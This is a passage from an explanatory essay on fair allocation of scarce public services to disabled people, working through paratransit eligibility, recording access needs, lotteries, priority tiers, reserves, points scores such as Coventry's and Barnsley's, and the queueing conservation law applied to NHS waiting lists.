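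In the sample case, the applicant covered the first three blocks of a test route at a steady pace in ten minutes, then took four minutes to cover the fourth. The test result, the applicant's own account and a professional's opinion all supported a limit of four blocks.

Suppose Grace has these conditions and asks for four trips:

| Trip | Journey to and from the stops | Weather | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
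| Library, Tuesday | Three flat blocks with kerb ramps | Clear | Bus |
| Library, Friday | The same | Snow | Paratransit |
| Her sister's house | Two steep blocks | Clear | Paratransit |
| New dentist | Two flat blocks, no information about ramps | Clear | Unknown |

To apply the rule, the operator needs a map of gradients and kerb ramps as well as facts about Grace. Because she books the day before, it also has to decide about Friday's trip on Thursday. If snow is possible but not certain, refusing her a seat could leave her stranded, while booking one could waste it. Being stranded would harm her more than a wasted seat would harm the operator, so an uncertain forecast should count in her favour. The same applies if snow might fall while she is out.

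Conditions can also apply to particular routes. In another sample case, a rider with an intellectual disability has learned to take the bus between home and work. He uses it for that journey and is eligible for paratransit on trips he hasn't learned to make by bus.

Conditional eligibility frees seats for people who can never use the bus, but it takes staff time and good maps. Federal commentary reproduced in Corada's *App D Subpart F* lets operators skip it and offer every trip to riders who can sometimes use the bus. The commentary also lets them rely on the rider's own judgement of a variable condition, or on a medical standard such as the time since a dialysis session. An operator that imposes conditions must give its reasons in writing, because the federal agency treats conditional eligibility as a partial refusal.

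### When a blank counts as "no need"

Suppose the map doesn't record whether a kerb on Grace's route to the dentist has a ramp. If the software assumes there is one, it sends her by bus, and she finds out whether the ramp exists only when she reaches the kerb.

The same mistake in a clinic affects more people. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients need a double appointment, but the need is recorded for only 45 of them. Software that treats a blank as "no need" gives the other 955 patients a ten-minute slot, which is too short for 105 of them (11%), or about two patients in every session of 18. The clinic also plans too few double slots in future, because its records understate demand.

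Those 105 patients may then leave without an examination. If staff log the visits as missed, the gap in the patients' records may lead a predictive model to rate them as healthy.

Booking software should store one of three values for each person: "asked, has needs", "asked, has none" or "not asked". A missing national flag doesn't distinguish the last two. According to an archived NHS Digital page, *Reasonable Adjustment Flag*, a person has a record in the national system only once a health or care worker has entered some adjustments. The software should therefore treat a missing flag as "not asked" unless a local record shows otherwise.

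The clinic then has to decide how to handle patients it hasn't asked about their access needs. Keeping two slots free in each session of 18 would cover the average shortfall, but would use 11% of its capacity. Adding a question to the appointment letter takes far fewer resources. NHS England's checklist suggests asking "do you require reasonable adjustments?" Many patients won't know the term "reasonable adjustments", so "Do you need more time, help moving, or someone with you?" would probably get more answers.

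A recorded need should trigger an action, such as a longer slot or a task with a deadline, instead of only appearing on a screen. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Ombudsman warns public services’ communications are falling short for people with disabilities* describes a self-employed man with dyslexia and ADHD who wanted to claim pandemic grants. The tax authority knew he needed support because it had sent him audio documents for years. It agreed to take his evidence by phone, but failed to call him over the next 14 months and then turned him down without hearing it. He missed out on £5,600.

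### Proof or trust

A service can take people's word that they need it, talk to each applicant for five minutes, or require a specialist's letter. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply and 900 of them need the service. The conversation wrongly turns away 18 of those 900 and screens out 50 of the 100 who don't need it. The letter requirement excludes 108 of the 900, including people who give up because they can't get a letter, and screens out 90 of the 100.

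| Method | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Total harm if the errors are equally bad | Total harm if a refusal is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conversation | 18 | 50 | 68 | 104 |
| Letter | 108 | 10 | 118 | 334 |

For a double appointment, trusting patients' requests is clearly best. A wrongful approval takes ten minutes of the clinic's time, so conversations to check requests would save about eight hours but take 83. A wrongful refusal wastes a ten-minute visit and leaves someone unexamined.

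Paratransit is a closer case. When the vans are full, a rider who could have taken the bus uses seats that others need. If everyone travels equally often, wrongly accepting that rider loses as many trips as wrongly refusing someone who needs the service. Judged by lost trips alone, the conversation does best. But refusing one person every trip seems worse than taking one trip from each of 100 riders, and if it is three times as bad, trust is slightly better.

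Strict proof does better when many applicants don't need the service. If 400 of the 1,000 didn't need it, and both kinds of error were equally bad, the totals would be 400 for trust, 212 for the conversation and 112 for the letter. So the choice depends heavily on the share of applicants who don't need the service, which public bodies rarely know, as the Blue Badge figures show. They could estimate it by approving everyone for a few months and thoroughly checking a random sample of 100, with staff helping those people gather the evidence. The share could still rise later if people heard that nobody checks.

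However a service records needs, it can ask for proof in proportion to the value of what it provides. Nobody gains much by falsely claiming to need a hoist, but a care budget is worth far more. Australia and Arkansas both use formal assessment tools to help set the amount of care.

### Privacy and reuse

Reusing information can save people from having to prove their disability twice. In the year to March 2025, 94.8% of the Blue Badges that councils issued without further assessment relied on a disability benefit award. But a wrong decision on the benefit also affects the badge, and the person has to go through the council's own assessment.

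NHS England's *What is the Reasonable Adjustment Digital Flag?* explains that the December 2025 standard replaced explicit consent with implied consent, so staff can now share the flag's details unless the patient objects. If they object, a separate code keeps the details local. The change will probably reach more people who need adjustments, since staff no longer have to ask permission first, but some patients won't know that a dentist or a care home can see the entry. Leaving out the diagnosis protects them only partly, because an entry such as "British Sign Language interpreter" reveals a good deal, and the code that allows sharing identifies the person as disabled.

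A greater risk is that a hospital will use the data to rank patients. The archived NHS Digital page limits the flag to direct care, meaning the treatment of the individual patient, and it isn't obvious that ordering a waiting list qualifies. Suppose Joan reports that she needs a hoist, and a model that predicts recovery from surgery learns that patients who need hoists recover less well. Her answer would then move her down the list. Once patients heard about this, some would stop reporting their needs, and staff would again find out only on the day. A hospital can prevent this by storing access needs separately and letting the scheduling software read them only after the ranking software has selected the next patient. If the hospital also wants to count what patients can't do as part of their need for treatment, it should ask about that separately and tell them what the answers are for.

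## Combining urgency, disability and waiting time into one rule

A clinic that has recorded everyone's urgency and access needs still needs a procedure for choosing whom to see. Suppose 100 people ask for an appointment next week and the clinic has 40 ten-minute slots. Twenty-five of them are disabled and need two slots each, and the other 75 need one each, so seeing everyone would take 125 slots. In a real clinic, many disabled people would need only one slot, and some other people would need two.

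### The same 40 slots under different rules

If the clinic wants to see as many people as possible, it books 40 people who need one slot each, and no disabled person gets an appointment. Software set to maximise attendances will produce this result even if nobody intends it.

In a lottery, the clinic draws names and gives each person the slots they need until the slots run out. The average request takes 1.25 slots, so about 32 people get in, 8 of them disabled. Disabled and non-disabled people both have a 32% chance. If one slot is left and the next person drawn needs two, skipping them for someone who needs one would slightly lower disabled people's chances every week. The clinic could instead see the person drawn and take the extra slot from next week's total.

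Managers might instead set aside 25% of the slots, because 25% of the people are disabled. Those 10 slots make five double appointments, so each disabled person has a 20% chance of getting one. If the other 30 slots go to the other 75 people, each of them has a 40% chance. For equal chances, the disabled group's share of the slots has to match its share of the slots requested, which is 50 out of 125, or 40%.

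All of these rules ignore urgency. Suppose the 100 requests divide like this:

| Tier | Disabled people | Others | Slots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Soon | 9 | 21 | 39 |
| Routine | 12 | 48 | 72 |

Under each of the rules so far, the clinic would see only about three of the ten urgent people in an average week. With strict priority tiers, it sees all ten, using 14 slots. The remaining 26 slots are enough for two-thirds of the "soon" group. If the clinic draws names within that tier, it sees 6 disabled people and 14 others from the group. In total, the clinic sees 30 people, 10 of them disabled, and no routine patients.

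Disabled people now have a 40% chance of being seen and others 27%, although the rule gives no credit for disability. This is because 13 of the 25 disabled people are in the top two tiers, compared with 27 of the other 75. A compromise is to see all the urgent people and hold a lottery for everyone else, which serves about 31 people and gives each "soon" or routine patient a 23% chance.

### The price of fairness

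The formula for the price of fairness is:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible total

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) uses this definition and credits it to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. The lottery's price, measured in people seen, is (40 − 32) ÷ 40, or 20%. The price would be about 9% if only one person in ten needed a double slot.

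The trade-off can look very different if the clinic counts something else. Suppose another week's wait lowers an urgent patient's health by 10 points, a "soon" patient's by 4 and a routine patient's by 1. The clinic can then avoid at most 193 points of harm with 40 slots.

| Rule | People seen | Disabled people's chance | Others' chance | Loss in people seen | Loss in harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
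| Most people | 40 | 0% | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| 10 slots set aside | 35 | 20% | 40% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Lottery, or 16 slots set aside | 32 | 32% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| Urgent first, then lottery | 31 | 36% | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Strict tiers | 30 | 40% | 27% | 25% | 7% |

Strict tiers have the largest loss of any rule when measured by headcount (25%) and the smallest when measured by harm avoided (7%), so opponents and supporters of the rule can each quote an accurate figure. Harm avoided is the better measure for a clinic where people get worse while they wait, though it depends on the values 10, 4 and 1, which somebody has to estimate.

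To reach 193 points, the clinic would see all the urgent patients and all 21 non-disabled "soon" patients but only two of the nine disabled "soon" patients, because each disabled patient takes two slots for the same benefit. It would give the last slot to a routine patient. The 7% loss therefore comes from giving disabled people in the "soon" tier the same chance as everyone else in it.

Theorists often use "price of fairness" to mean a worst case. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) defines it as the largest loss across all possible cases, and *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) shows that this loss can be very high even when two groups are almost alike. Designers therefore cannot rely on a general upper limit, but a public body can calculate the loss on its own requests.

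### Strict tiers and weighted shares

Moon and Guha give formulas for two common designs. Under strict tiers, a person's chance depends on where the capacity runs out:

- In a tier that the provider can serve in full, the chance is 1.
- In the tier where capacity runs out, the chance is (capacity − places used by higher tiers) ÷ size of the tier.
- In every tier below that, the chance is 0.

The model gives each person one unit, so sizes here must be measured in slots. The chance for someone in the "soon" tier is (40 − 14) ÷ 39, or 67%.

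Under weighted shares, every category gets part of the capacity:

chance = (category's weight ÷ sum of all weights) × capacity ÷ size of the category, up to a maximum of 1

With weights of 5 for urgent, 3 for soon and 2 for routine, the categories get 20, 12 and 8 slots. The urgent group needs only 14, and in Moon and Guha's simplified version the other six slots go unused. If the clinic gives them to the "soon" group, every urgent patient gets a slot, "soon" patients have a 46% chance and routine patients still have an 11% chance.

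Moon and Guha use two measures to compare groups. One is the absolute gap between the groups' chances. The other is the logarithm of the ratio between them, which treats "twice as likely" and "half as likely" as equally large differences. They also add a tiny constant to both chances so that the ratio exists when one is zero. In this table the clinic uses strict tiers and only the number of slots changes:

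| Slots | Disabled people's chance | Others' chance | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 53 | 52% | 36% | 16 points | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40% | 27% | 13 points | 1.5 |
| 14 | 16% | 8% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 7 | 8% | 4% | 4 points | 2.0 |

As slots become scarce, the absolute gap shrinks while the ratio rises, so a manager watching only the gap would think the rule was becoming more equal. Moon and Guha suggest that the ratio is closer to what applicants experience.

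The result that the ratio can grow without limit needs the further condition that one group has nobody in the top tier, which isn't true in this example. If both groups have people in that tier, then once only the top tier gets anything, the ratio depends on how many of each group are in it and stays the same however scarce the service becomes. The formulas also assume a single round of allocation and equal chances within the tier where capacity runs out.

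In Moon and Guha's illustration, which uses shelter data from a large North American city, families get priority over single adults, and refugees are more likely than others to be in families. When there is housing for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees get a place, compared with 4.4% of others. Refugees are therefore about 26% more likely to be housed, and reducing the number of places further would not widen this gap. Weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults reduce the gap to 13%.

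The condition is easy to meet by mistake. Suppose the clinic's phone triage wrongly puts the four urgent disabled people in the "soon" tier. In an ordinary week with 40 slots, disabled people's overall chance of being seen falls only from 40% to 38%. If a staff shortage cuts the slots to ten, other people are more than twice as likely to be seen as disabled people. With eight slots they are about four times as likely, and with six no disabled person is seen.

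### Points scores and what the weights mean

The Barnsley score for hospital waiting lists and the US lung allocation score are both points scores. Suppose the clinic uses this one:

- 16 points for urgent, 8 for soon and 0 for routine
- 4 points if the condition now stops the person doing something they need to do every day, such as dressing
- 1 point for each week waited

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. Each step of urgency is worth eight weeks of waiting, and losing a daily activity is worth four. A routine patient who has waited 16 weeks ties with an urgent patient who rang today. People can debate this comparison much more easily than the numbers 16, 8 and 1. The exchange rates also set how much longer one patient may wait because another is worse affected, which Hobbs left open.

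This score gives no points for needing a double slot, which only affects the length of the appointment. The software must rank people by points, not points per slot. Otherwise, an urgent patient who needs two slots would be ranked with 8 points instead of 16, in effect losing eight weeks of waiting time because of a disability.

The main fault of strict tiers is that routine patients may never be seen. Points for waiting prevent this, but they can delay urgent patients if demand stays above capacity. As the list grows, the score needed for an appointment rises, and once it passes 16, even new urgent patients have to wait. Capping the waiting points would protect urgent patients, but routine patients might again never be seen. A sounder design puts urgent patients in their own tier and counts waiting time among the rest.

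Scores used in practice contain trade-offs that few people would state openly. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a ventilator score that many US hospitals adapted. The score gives one to four points each for organ failure, other illnesses and age, and patients with the lowest totals go first. Being over 74 instead of under 41 adds three points, as much as having the worst organ failure instead of the mildest. These differences count equally because both scales happen to run from one to four, not for any medical reason.

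*A hybrid AHP and K-means model for biopsychosocial surgical prioritization* (Silva-Aravena, Morales and D'Afonseca, 2026) derives weights for 20 factors at a Chilean ear, nose and throat unit. Seven doctors rated each factor from 0 to 10, and a factor's weight is the sum of its ratings divided by the sum of all ratings.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severity | 0.081 |
| Urgency | 0.076 |
| Sleep disorder | 0.063 |
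| Time on the list | 0.062 |
| Needing a caregiver | 0.043 |
| Pain | 0.040 |
| Difficulty getting to hospital | 0.028 |

Urgency makes up under 8% of the score, less than twice the weight given to needing a caregiver. This is partly due to the method. When doctors rate 20 factors and think most of them matter, the weights end up close together, so several minor factors can outweigh a major one.

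The exchange rate between factors also depends on how their answers are scored, not only on their weights. For many factors, a patient's value is the doctors' rating of the patient's answer divided by the sum of their ratings for all the possible answers. Suppose a pain question has three answers, which the doctors rate 2, 5 and 9. Going from the mildest to the worst raises the value by 7/16, or 0.44. With five answers rated 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it raises the value by 8/25, or 0.32. Adding two answers to the form would therefore cut the influence of pain by about a quarter, even with the same weight.

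When Silva-Aravena and colleagues changed each weight by 10%, one at a time, 93% of the 205 patients stayed in the same priority group. That is reasonably stable, but about 14 patients changed groups because of a difference in weight too small for most doctors to justify. The paper's reported fall in urgent admissions, from 17.4% to 10.2%, comes from a simulation, not from patients treated under the new order.

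Pathak and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is using a single list. Minnesota and New York considered giving health workers priority for ventilators but dropped the idea, because on a single list the workers might have taken every machine. The clinic would have the same problem if it put disabled people first. They would take all 40 slots, 20 of them would be seen, and nobody else would be seen.

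### Reserves and the order of filling them

In a reserve system, each category of places has its own ranking, so a provider can favour a group for some places without favouring it for all. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) adds that people can use different evidence for different reserves, so a hoist record could count for one reserve without being converted into points and weighed against someone else's pain.

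Pathak and colleagues set three minimum requirements. Only people eligible for a category may take its places, no place may stay empty while someone eligible for it goes without, and nobody may get a place in a category while someone who ranks higher in it gets no place at all. When people qualify for more than one category, several different allocations can meet these requirements. For example, a disabled person may be able to use both reserved and open places.

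Suppose the clinic ignores urgency and reserves five of its 40 slots for disabled people, who can also compete for the other 35. It gives everyone one lottery number and fills both sets of slots in order of that number. If it fills the reserved slots first, they go to the five disabled people with the best numbers, who would have got in anyway because a plain lottery already admits about eight disabled people. The open slots then go to the best remaining numbers, and the final list is the same as it would be without a reserve.

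If the clinic fills the open slots first, about 6 disabled people and 18 others get in. The reserved slots then go to 5 more disabled people, for a total of about 11. Economists call the reserved-first version a minimum guarantee, because it has an effect only when fewer people than the guaranteed number would otherwise get in. They call the open-first version "over and above".

| How the clinic fills the ten reserved slots | Disabled people's chance | Others' chance |
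|---|---|---|
| Disabled people may use only the reserved slots | 20% | 40% |
| Reserved slots first, same lottery numbers | 32% | 32% |
| Reserved and open slots at the same time | 35% | 30% |
| Reserved slots first, new draw for open slots | 41% | 26% |
| Open slots first | 44% | 24% |

The effect of reserving a quarter of slots for disabled people can depend on the order in which the slots are filled. Boston reserved half of each school's seats for children living within walking distance, as a compromise between neighbourhood schools and free choice. The software filled those seats first, and *Reversing Reserves* recounts that it took over a decade for anyone to discover that the reserve did very little. Boston then abandoned the reserve.

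*Reversing Reserves* also tested whether people understand the effect. It asked 1,013 Americans to imagine belonging to the favoured group and paid them according to how well they chose between pairs of reserve systems. About 40% of choices followed the number of reserved places and ignored the order, and only about 3% followed the best strategy. People with more education were more likely to make this mistake, so a consultation document that only mentions the order probably won't make the effect clear. It would be better to show the expected numbers for each group, as in the table.

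The advice to fill a group's reserve last to help that group is reliable only in simple systems. Pathak and colleagues prove that moving a favoured group's reserve later never harms the group if people outside it can take its unused places, there are at most five categories, and nobody belongs to more than one favoured group. They also give an example with six categories where it does. A clinic with reserves for disabled people, carers and long waiters would not meet the condition on overlapping groups, since many people are in two of them.

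*The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions* (Noda and Yago, 2026) finds a similar limit when each block of places has its own ranking. Swapping the last two blocks always favours the one that becomes last, but swapping two blocks that have another block after them can have the opposite effect. The safest check is to run both orders on last year's requests and compare who would have got in.

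Some Chilean schools reserve places both for disadvantaged pupils and for high achievers, and rank the two groups differently. The law doesn't settle which reserve is filled first, but the order can matter a lot. In *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026) reconstructed nine years of admissions and examined 127 cases in which a school programme ran both reserves in the same year. In 25 of them, the system used fewer reserved places for eligible pupils than it could have. Most of that shortfall affected only which category an admitted pupil counted under, not who got in. If the order had been reversed, the system would have fallen short in 104 cases, and many more of them would have affected who got in.

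### Rules that depend less on the order

Delacrétaz (2020), in *Processing Reserves Simultaneously*, proposes filling all the categories at once. Anyone who qualifies through two categories takes up half a place in each, which leaves the other halves for people further down both lists. His example is a school with two seats for local children and two open seats. If the local seats are filled first, the reserve has no effect, and if they are filled last, all four seats go to local children. Filling them together admits three local children and one from further away. The middle row of the clinic's table extends this idea to people who need two slots. The main advantage is that the size of a reserve then indicates how much effect it has.

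Delacrétaz's method can split a person between categories in its calculations. Aziz and Brandl (2024), in *Efficient and Fair Healthcare Rationing*, assign each person to a single category, chosen to serve as many people as possible. Suppose a clinic reserves one place for someone who needs a hoist and one for someone who has waited over six months. Priya qualifies for both places, and Tom qualifies only for the hoist place. If the software gives Priya the hoist place, the long-wait place stays empty and Tom gets nothing. Aziz and Brandl's rule must give Priya the long-wait place and Tom the hoist place.

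The Reverse Rejecting rule works even when each category ranks people quite differently. It also guarantees that nobody loses a place by moving up a category's ranking, so a disabled person can never lose an appointment by reporting a problem that raises their priority. A further version lets the designer fill some open places before the reserved ones and the rest afterwards, so it covers both the minimum guarantee and the over-and-above approach.

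The model's weakness for the clinic is that it gives everyone exactly one unit. If some people need two slots, serving the largest number would again fill the open places with people who need one. The clinic could avoid this by reserving double appointments and counting each as one unit.

### Requests that arrive one at a time

The examples so far assume that the clinic sees all 100 requests before it answers any. Many services have to answer each caller at once. Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, study this case with people who ask for different numbers of units and groups weighted by urgency. Fairness here means that each group receives, on average, at least a set fraction of what it asked for, multiplied by its weight. The largest fraction that any method can promise in every case is:

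1 ÷ (1 + *R*), where *R* = weighted demand ÷ capacity

If the urgent group has a weight of 1, "soon" 0.5 and routine 0.1, weighted demand is 14 + 19.5 + 7.2, or about 41 slots. *R* is then about 1 and the fraction about a half, so the clinic can promise urgent patients 50% of the slots they need, "soon" patients 25% and routine patients 5%. It could promise nearly twice as much if it could see every request first, which is a good reason to collect non-urgent requests for a few days before allocating them. If requests follow a steady pattern through the week, the fraction rises to about 63%.

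These guarantees rely on giving some people part of what they asked for, and Averbakh and colleagues prove that all-or-nothing rules can't match them. Partial help is useful with food parcels and often with home care. But a patient who needs 20 minutes on a hoist gains nothing from ten, so a clinic can't rely on the guarantees.

### Aiming at equal outcomes

Because a care budget can be divided, its designers can also consider how well off each person ends up. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, give each person a starting level of wellbeing and judge an allocation by the level they reach. Suppose a council has 12 hours of care a week to divide between two people. Leah starts at 20 points and gains 2 for each hour of care, while Sam starts at 40 and gains 5.

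Their basic test is that nobody should prefer the other person's final position after ignoring one of that person's hours. Each person values the hours by what they themselves would gain from them. Leah would accept no fewer than 11 hours. Sam would object if she got more than 8, because at his rate of gain she would need only four hours to catch up. No division of the 12 hours satisfies both, and Boehmer and Kreisel show that in larger cases it is computationally hard even to determine whether such a division exists.

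They offer a weaker test that can always be met, along with a simple procedure. The person who starts lowest chooses until they reach the next person's starting level, and then the two take turns. Leah takes ten hours, which brings her to Sam's starting level of 40, and then each takes one of the last two hours. Leah ends at 42 and Sam at 45.

With six hours each, they would have ended at 32 and 70, a total gain of 42. Equalising their outcomes reduces the total gain to 27. Giving Sam all the hours would have produced a gain of 60, so equal outcomes lose 55% of that gain and equal hours lose 30%. Few councils would accept equal outcomes if Leah gained almost nothing from each extra hour, but the calculation shows how much they would be giving up. It also requires comparing Leah's wellbeing with Sam's on one scale, which is as hard here as it was for quality-adjusted life years.

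### Who should choose the weights

Experts usually set the weights. They know things most people don't, such as how fast an untreated infection spreads, but they have no special knowledge of how many weeks of waiting should outweigh one step of urgency. In the Chilean unit, all seven raters were doctors from one hospital, and the paper suggests a broader panel.

Public deliberation is a better way to make those value judgements, as long as people can see the consequences. Participants could compare pairs of cases and say when the two should tie. If they think a routine patient who has waited 20 weeks should tie with a "soon" patient who rang today, one step of urgency is worth 20 weeks, and the software can use that figure. The Coventry workshops showed that people can do such demanding work in 12 hours. India adopted its present reserves for government jobs after a decade of public discussion,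 according to Pathak and colleagues. Any such panel should include disabled people and people who would wait longer because of the result.

Optimisation can also produce a weight. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) uses a model to calculate how much the worst-off should count when ventilators run short, and the result shifts towards efficiency as ventilators become scarcer. There is a case for this, because in a severe shortage every extra unit given to one patient displaces someone else in danger. But the people who need the most capacity would then lose their protection when competition for it is greatest. A public body that accepts the argument should decide in advance how scarce the service must be before the weights change, and tell people, instead of letting the software adjust them during the shortage.

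## Worked case: hospital waiting lists and appointments

When theatre time is fixed, the delay that priority causes for other patients depends on how much of that time the priority group uses. Suppose the priority group uses 5% of theatre time, and a new rule cuts its average wait by 19 weeks. The average wait for the other patients, who use the remaining 95%, rises by one week, because 5 × 19 = 95 × 1.

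Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist, proved the general result in 1965. It is known as the conservation law:

(group 1's share of capacity × its average wait) + (group 2's share × its average wait) + … = a constant

The shares measure theatre time, not numbers of patients. If five in every 100 patients get priority and their operations take twice as long as everyone else's, they use about 9.5% of the time. Cutting their wait by 19 weeks then adds two weeks to everyone else's.

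Kleinrock's proof concerns a queue with a single server, which here would be one operating theatre, and it needs these conditions:

- The theatre never stands idle while someone is waiting.
- Patients stay on the list until they have their operation.
- Changing the order doesn't change how long anyone's operation takes.
- Staff finish one operation before they start the next.
- Within a group, the order doesn't depend on how long each person's operation will take.
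- New patients join at random times, at a steady average rate that the theatre can keep up with.

No real waiting list meets all of these. Some patients die, pay for private surgery or have an emergency operation. Delay can also add to the work. *Mapping strategies for reducing inequalities in adult elective surgical care* (Hurndall, Lunova and colleagues, 2026) links longer waits to more complex operations. If priority goes to patients whose operations would otherwise have become more complicated, the others may lose less than the arithmetic predicts. Even so, the law is a useful check on any claim that a new order has shortened everybody's wait.

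### Coventry's tool

After the pandemic, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire built the Health Equity And Referral To Treatment tool (HEARTT). Kiran Patel, the trust's medical director, says it combines clinical, social and demographic information with waiting times. The trust says it still treats patients in order of clinical priority, so the tool mainly matters among patients with the same surgical code.

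A presentation to NHS managers by Patel and Abeyratne (2023), in *Race Equality and Health Inequalities*, compares two patients waiting for a knee replacement. Both have priority P3 (surgery within three months). Patient A has waited 15 weeks and Patient B 47 weeks, so B would normally go first. The tool also shows that A is 75, has seven other conditions, lives in a deprived area, recently went to the emergency department after a fall, and has a separate referral for suspected cancer. B is 54 and smokes.

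The fall is the best reason to treat A sooner, because it suggests that waiting is already doing harm. The seven other conditions may make the wait more dangerous, but they may also make the operation riskier and its benefit smaller. Living in a deprived area is a stand-in for facts the hospital could ask about, such as whether A has help at home. A is presented as having passed the deadline for P3, but at 47 weeks B must have passed it by much more, unless a surgeon changed B's code recently. A rule that gives points for a missed deadline has to give them to both patients.

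Patel and Abeyratne don't give the tool's weights, so an outsider can't work out how many weeks of waiting count the same as a fall. They show a hip patient who moved from 200th on the list to next in line, which pushed each of the 199 people ahead back only one place. How much longer patients like B wait depends on how many others make similar jumps, and a limit on how long anyone can wait would protect them.

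In trauma and orthopaedics, the average wait fell from 37 weeks to 29 for patients from the most deprived areas and from 32 to 28 for those from the least deprived, narrowing the gap from five weeks to one. By the conservation law, a new order alone can't shorten the wait for everyone, so either the trust did more operations, fewer people joined the list, or patients from areas in between waited longer. Patel says waits fell for all, which points to the first two explanations. Hurndall and colleagues also report that the number of Coventry patients waiting over a year fell by 25% in the first three months. Neither result has a comparison hospital.

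It isn't clear how much the social information affects the order. In *Tackling health inequalities on NHS waiting lists*, Robertson, Blythe and Jefferies (2023) studied local schemes, including the use of AI to reorder lists, and found no example of a trust using social factors to set priority. This finding is hard to reconcile with Patel's description. Booking staff may see a patient's deprivation on the screen while clinical factors mostly determine the order.

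### Barnsley's points

Barnsley Hospital built on Coventry's work to make its own points score, Waiting Healthy: a List Equity Score (WHaLES). Barnsley Hospital's *Making our waiting lists fairer* sets out the most points a patient can get for each factor:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Time waited since referral | 10 |
| Clinical priority | 3 |
| Other illnesses | 3 |
| Deprivation of the patient's area | 3 |
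| Appointments missed in the past year | 3 |
| Deadline for the clinical priority already passed | 2 |
| Emergency department visits in the past year | 2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2 |
| Readmission within 60 days | 1 |
| Emergency admission in the past year | 1 |
| Learning disability | 1 |
| Age band | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 1 |

The hospital's table lists learning disability twice, apparently by mistake, since its worked example scores it once. Counted once, learning disability is worth one point out of 33.

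Barnsley Hospital doesn't explain how weeks become points, but the patient in its example got none for an 11-week wait. Suppose patients earn one point for every four full weeks beyond the twelfth, so that someone who has waited a year gets all ten. Three invented patients are waiting for the same routine operation, and none of them gets points for clinical priority or for the factors missing from this table:

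| | Helen | Marcus | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks waited | 24 | 32 | 44 |
| Points for waiting | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Points for deprivation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Points for other illnesses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Points for learning disability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The disability point puts Helen ahead of Marcus. Without it, they would tie on 5, and staff would probably take Marcus first because he has waited longer. Dev is well ahead either way. On this scale the point is worth four weeks of waiting, and it can only affect the order of patients whose scores are otherwise equal or one point apart.

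Suppose Helen had also missed two appointments because she couldn't read the letters. At one point each, they would bring her score up to Dev's. A patient can therefore get more points for the results of a barrier than for the disability behind it. That is defensible, because a missed appointment is evidence that this patient has had trouble getting care. But the first remedy is to send her a letter she can read, which would not make Marcus or Dev wait longer.

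Barnsley's example patient was 68, had waited 11 weeks and had the lowest ordinary priority code, P4. The patient scored nine points, all for health inequality, and moved from 142nd to 9th on the list. Since so few people ranked above a patient with nine points, most scores were probably low and close together. On such a list, one point for a learning disability could move someone up many places.

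The same example shows that the score can rank a less urgent patient above a more urgent one. A P2 patient should have surgery within a month. If that patient joined the list yesterday and has no other points, the score is at most three, and passing the one-month deadline would add only two more. The P4 patient with nine points would go first. This did no harm in the pilot, which covered non-urgent ear, nose and throat surgery and let staff depart from the suggested order. Staff had also agreed to put mastoidectomies (removal of infected bone behind the ear) first. But the hospital hopes to extend the score to all priority groups, and it should then use the score to rank patients only within each priority code.

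Learning disability is the only disability that the score counts separately. Joan's stroke would count under other illnesses, because the index that Barnsley uses includes stroke and paralysis, but a deaf patient would get no points for being deaf. Patients get the learning disability point only if someone has recorded the disability. The ethnicity point needs a separate legal justification, because the *Equality Act 2010* gives hospitals more freedom to favour disabled people than to favour an ethnic group.

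### Programmes for patients with learning disabilities

Three English trusts have gone further than a single point and given patients with learning disabilities priority as a group:

| Trust | What it did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barts Health, London | Priority, with reserved and extra theatre slots proposed | Waited 126 days longer than other patients (July 2021) | 5 days longer (September 2022) |
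| Calderdale and Huddersfield | Priority after cancer and urgent patients, with extra dental theatre sessions | 77 patients waiting (2021) | All 77 treated |
| Mid Yorkshire | A place on a theatre list within eight weeks of the decision to operate | Longer waits, no figure | No figure |

The Barts team found the gap by adding learning disability to a dashboard of waiting times. The Strategy Unit's *LD Prioritisation Initiative, Barts Health NHS Trust* reports that the longest waits were mainly in restorative dentistry and oral surgery. Staff worked with each specialty to find the causes, then proposed reserved and additional slots and anaesthetists who knew how to work with patients with learning disabilities. The advice also included early appointments, so that patients didn't become distressed by waiting on the day, and quiet rooms for discussing consent. Several of these measures are reasonable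 adjustments and don't require reordering the list.

People with learning disabilities made up less than 1% of the Barts list. The conservation law implies that if the trust had closed the gap purely by reordering patients, everyone else would have waited about a day longer. If the priority patients' operations had taken twice as long as others', the extra wait would have been about two and a half days.

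It is much less certain that the programme caused the whole improvement, because there is no comparison trust. The Strategy Unit reports only the difference between the two groups' waits, so some of the 121 days could come from other patients waiting longer. Hurndall and colleagues at one point describe the 96% reduction as a cut in waiting time, but it was a cut in the gap between the groups. In the same period, every trust was told under the national recovery plan of February 2022 to treat the patients who had waited longest, which would have helped a group with unusually long waits even without the programme.

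The group may also have changed. Barts trained staff to record learning disabilities better, and hospitals are more likely to have missed the mild ones. If patients with mild disabilities had ordinary waits, adding them to the group would have shortened its average without anyone having an operation sooner. These explanations don't easily account for a fall from 126 days to five, especially as the trust reports that the gap has stayed small. But a similar trust without a programme might have seen a good part of that fall.

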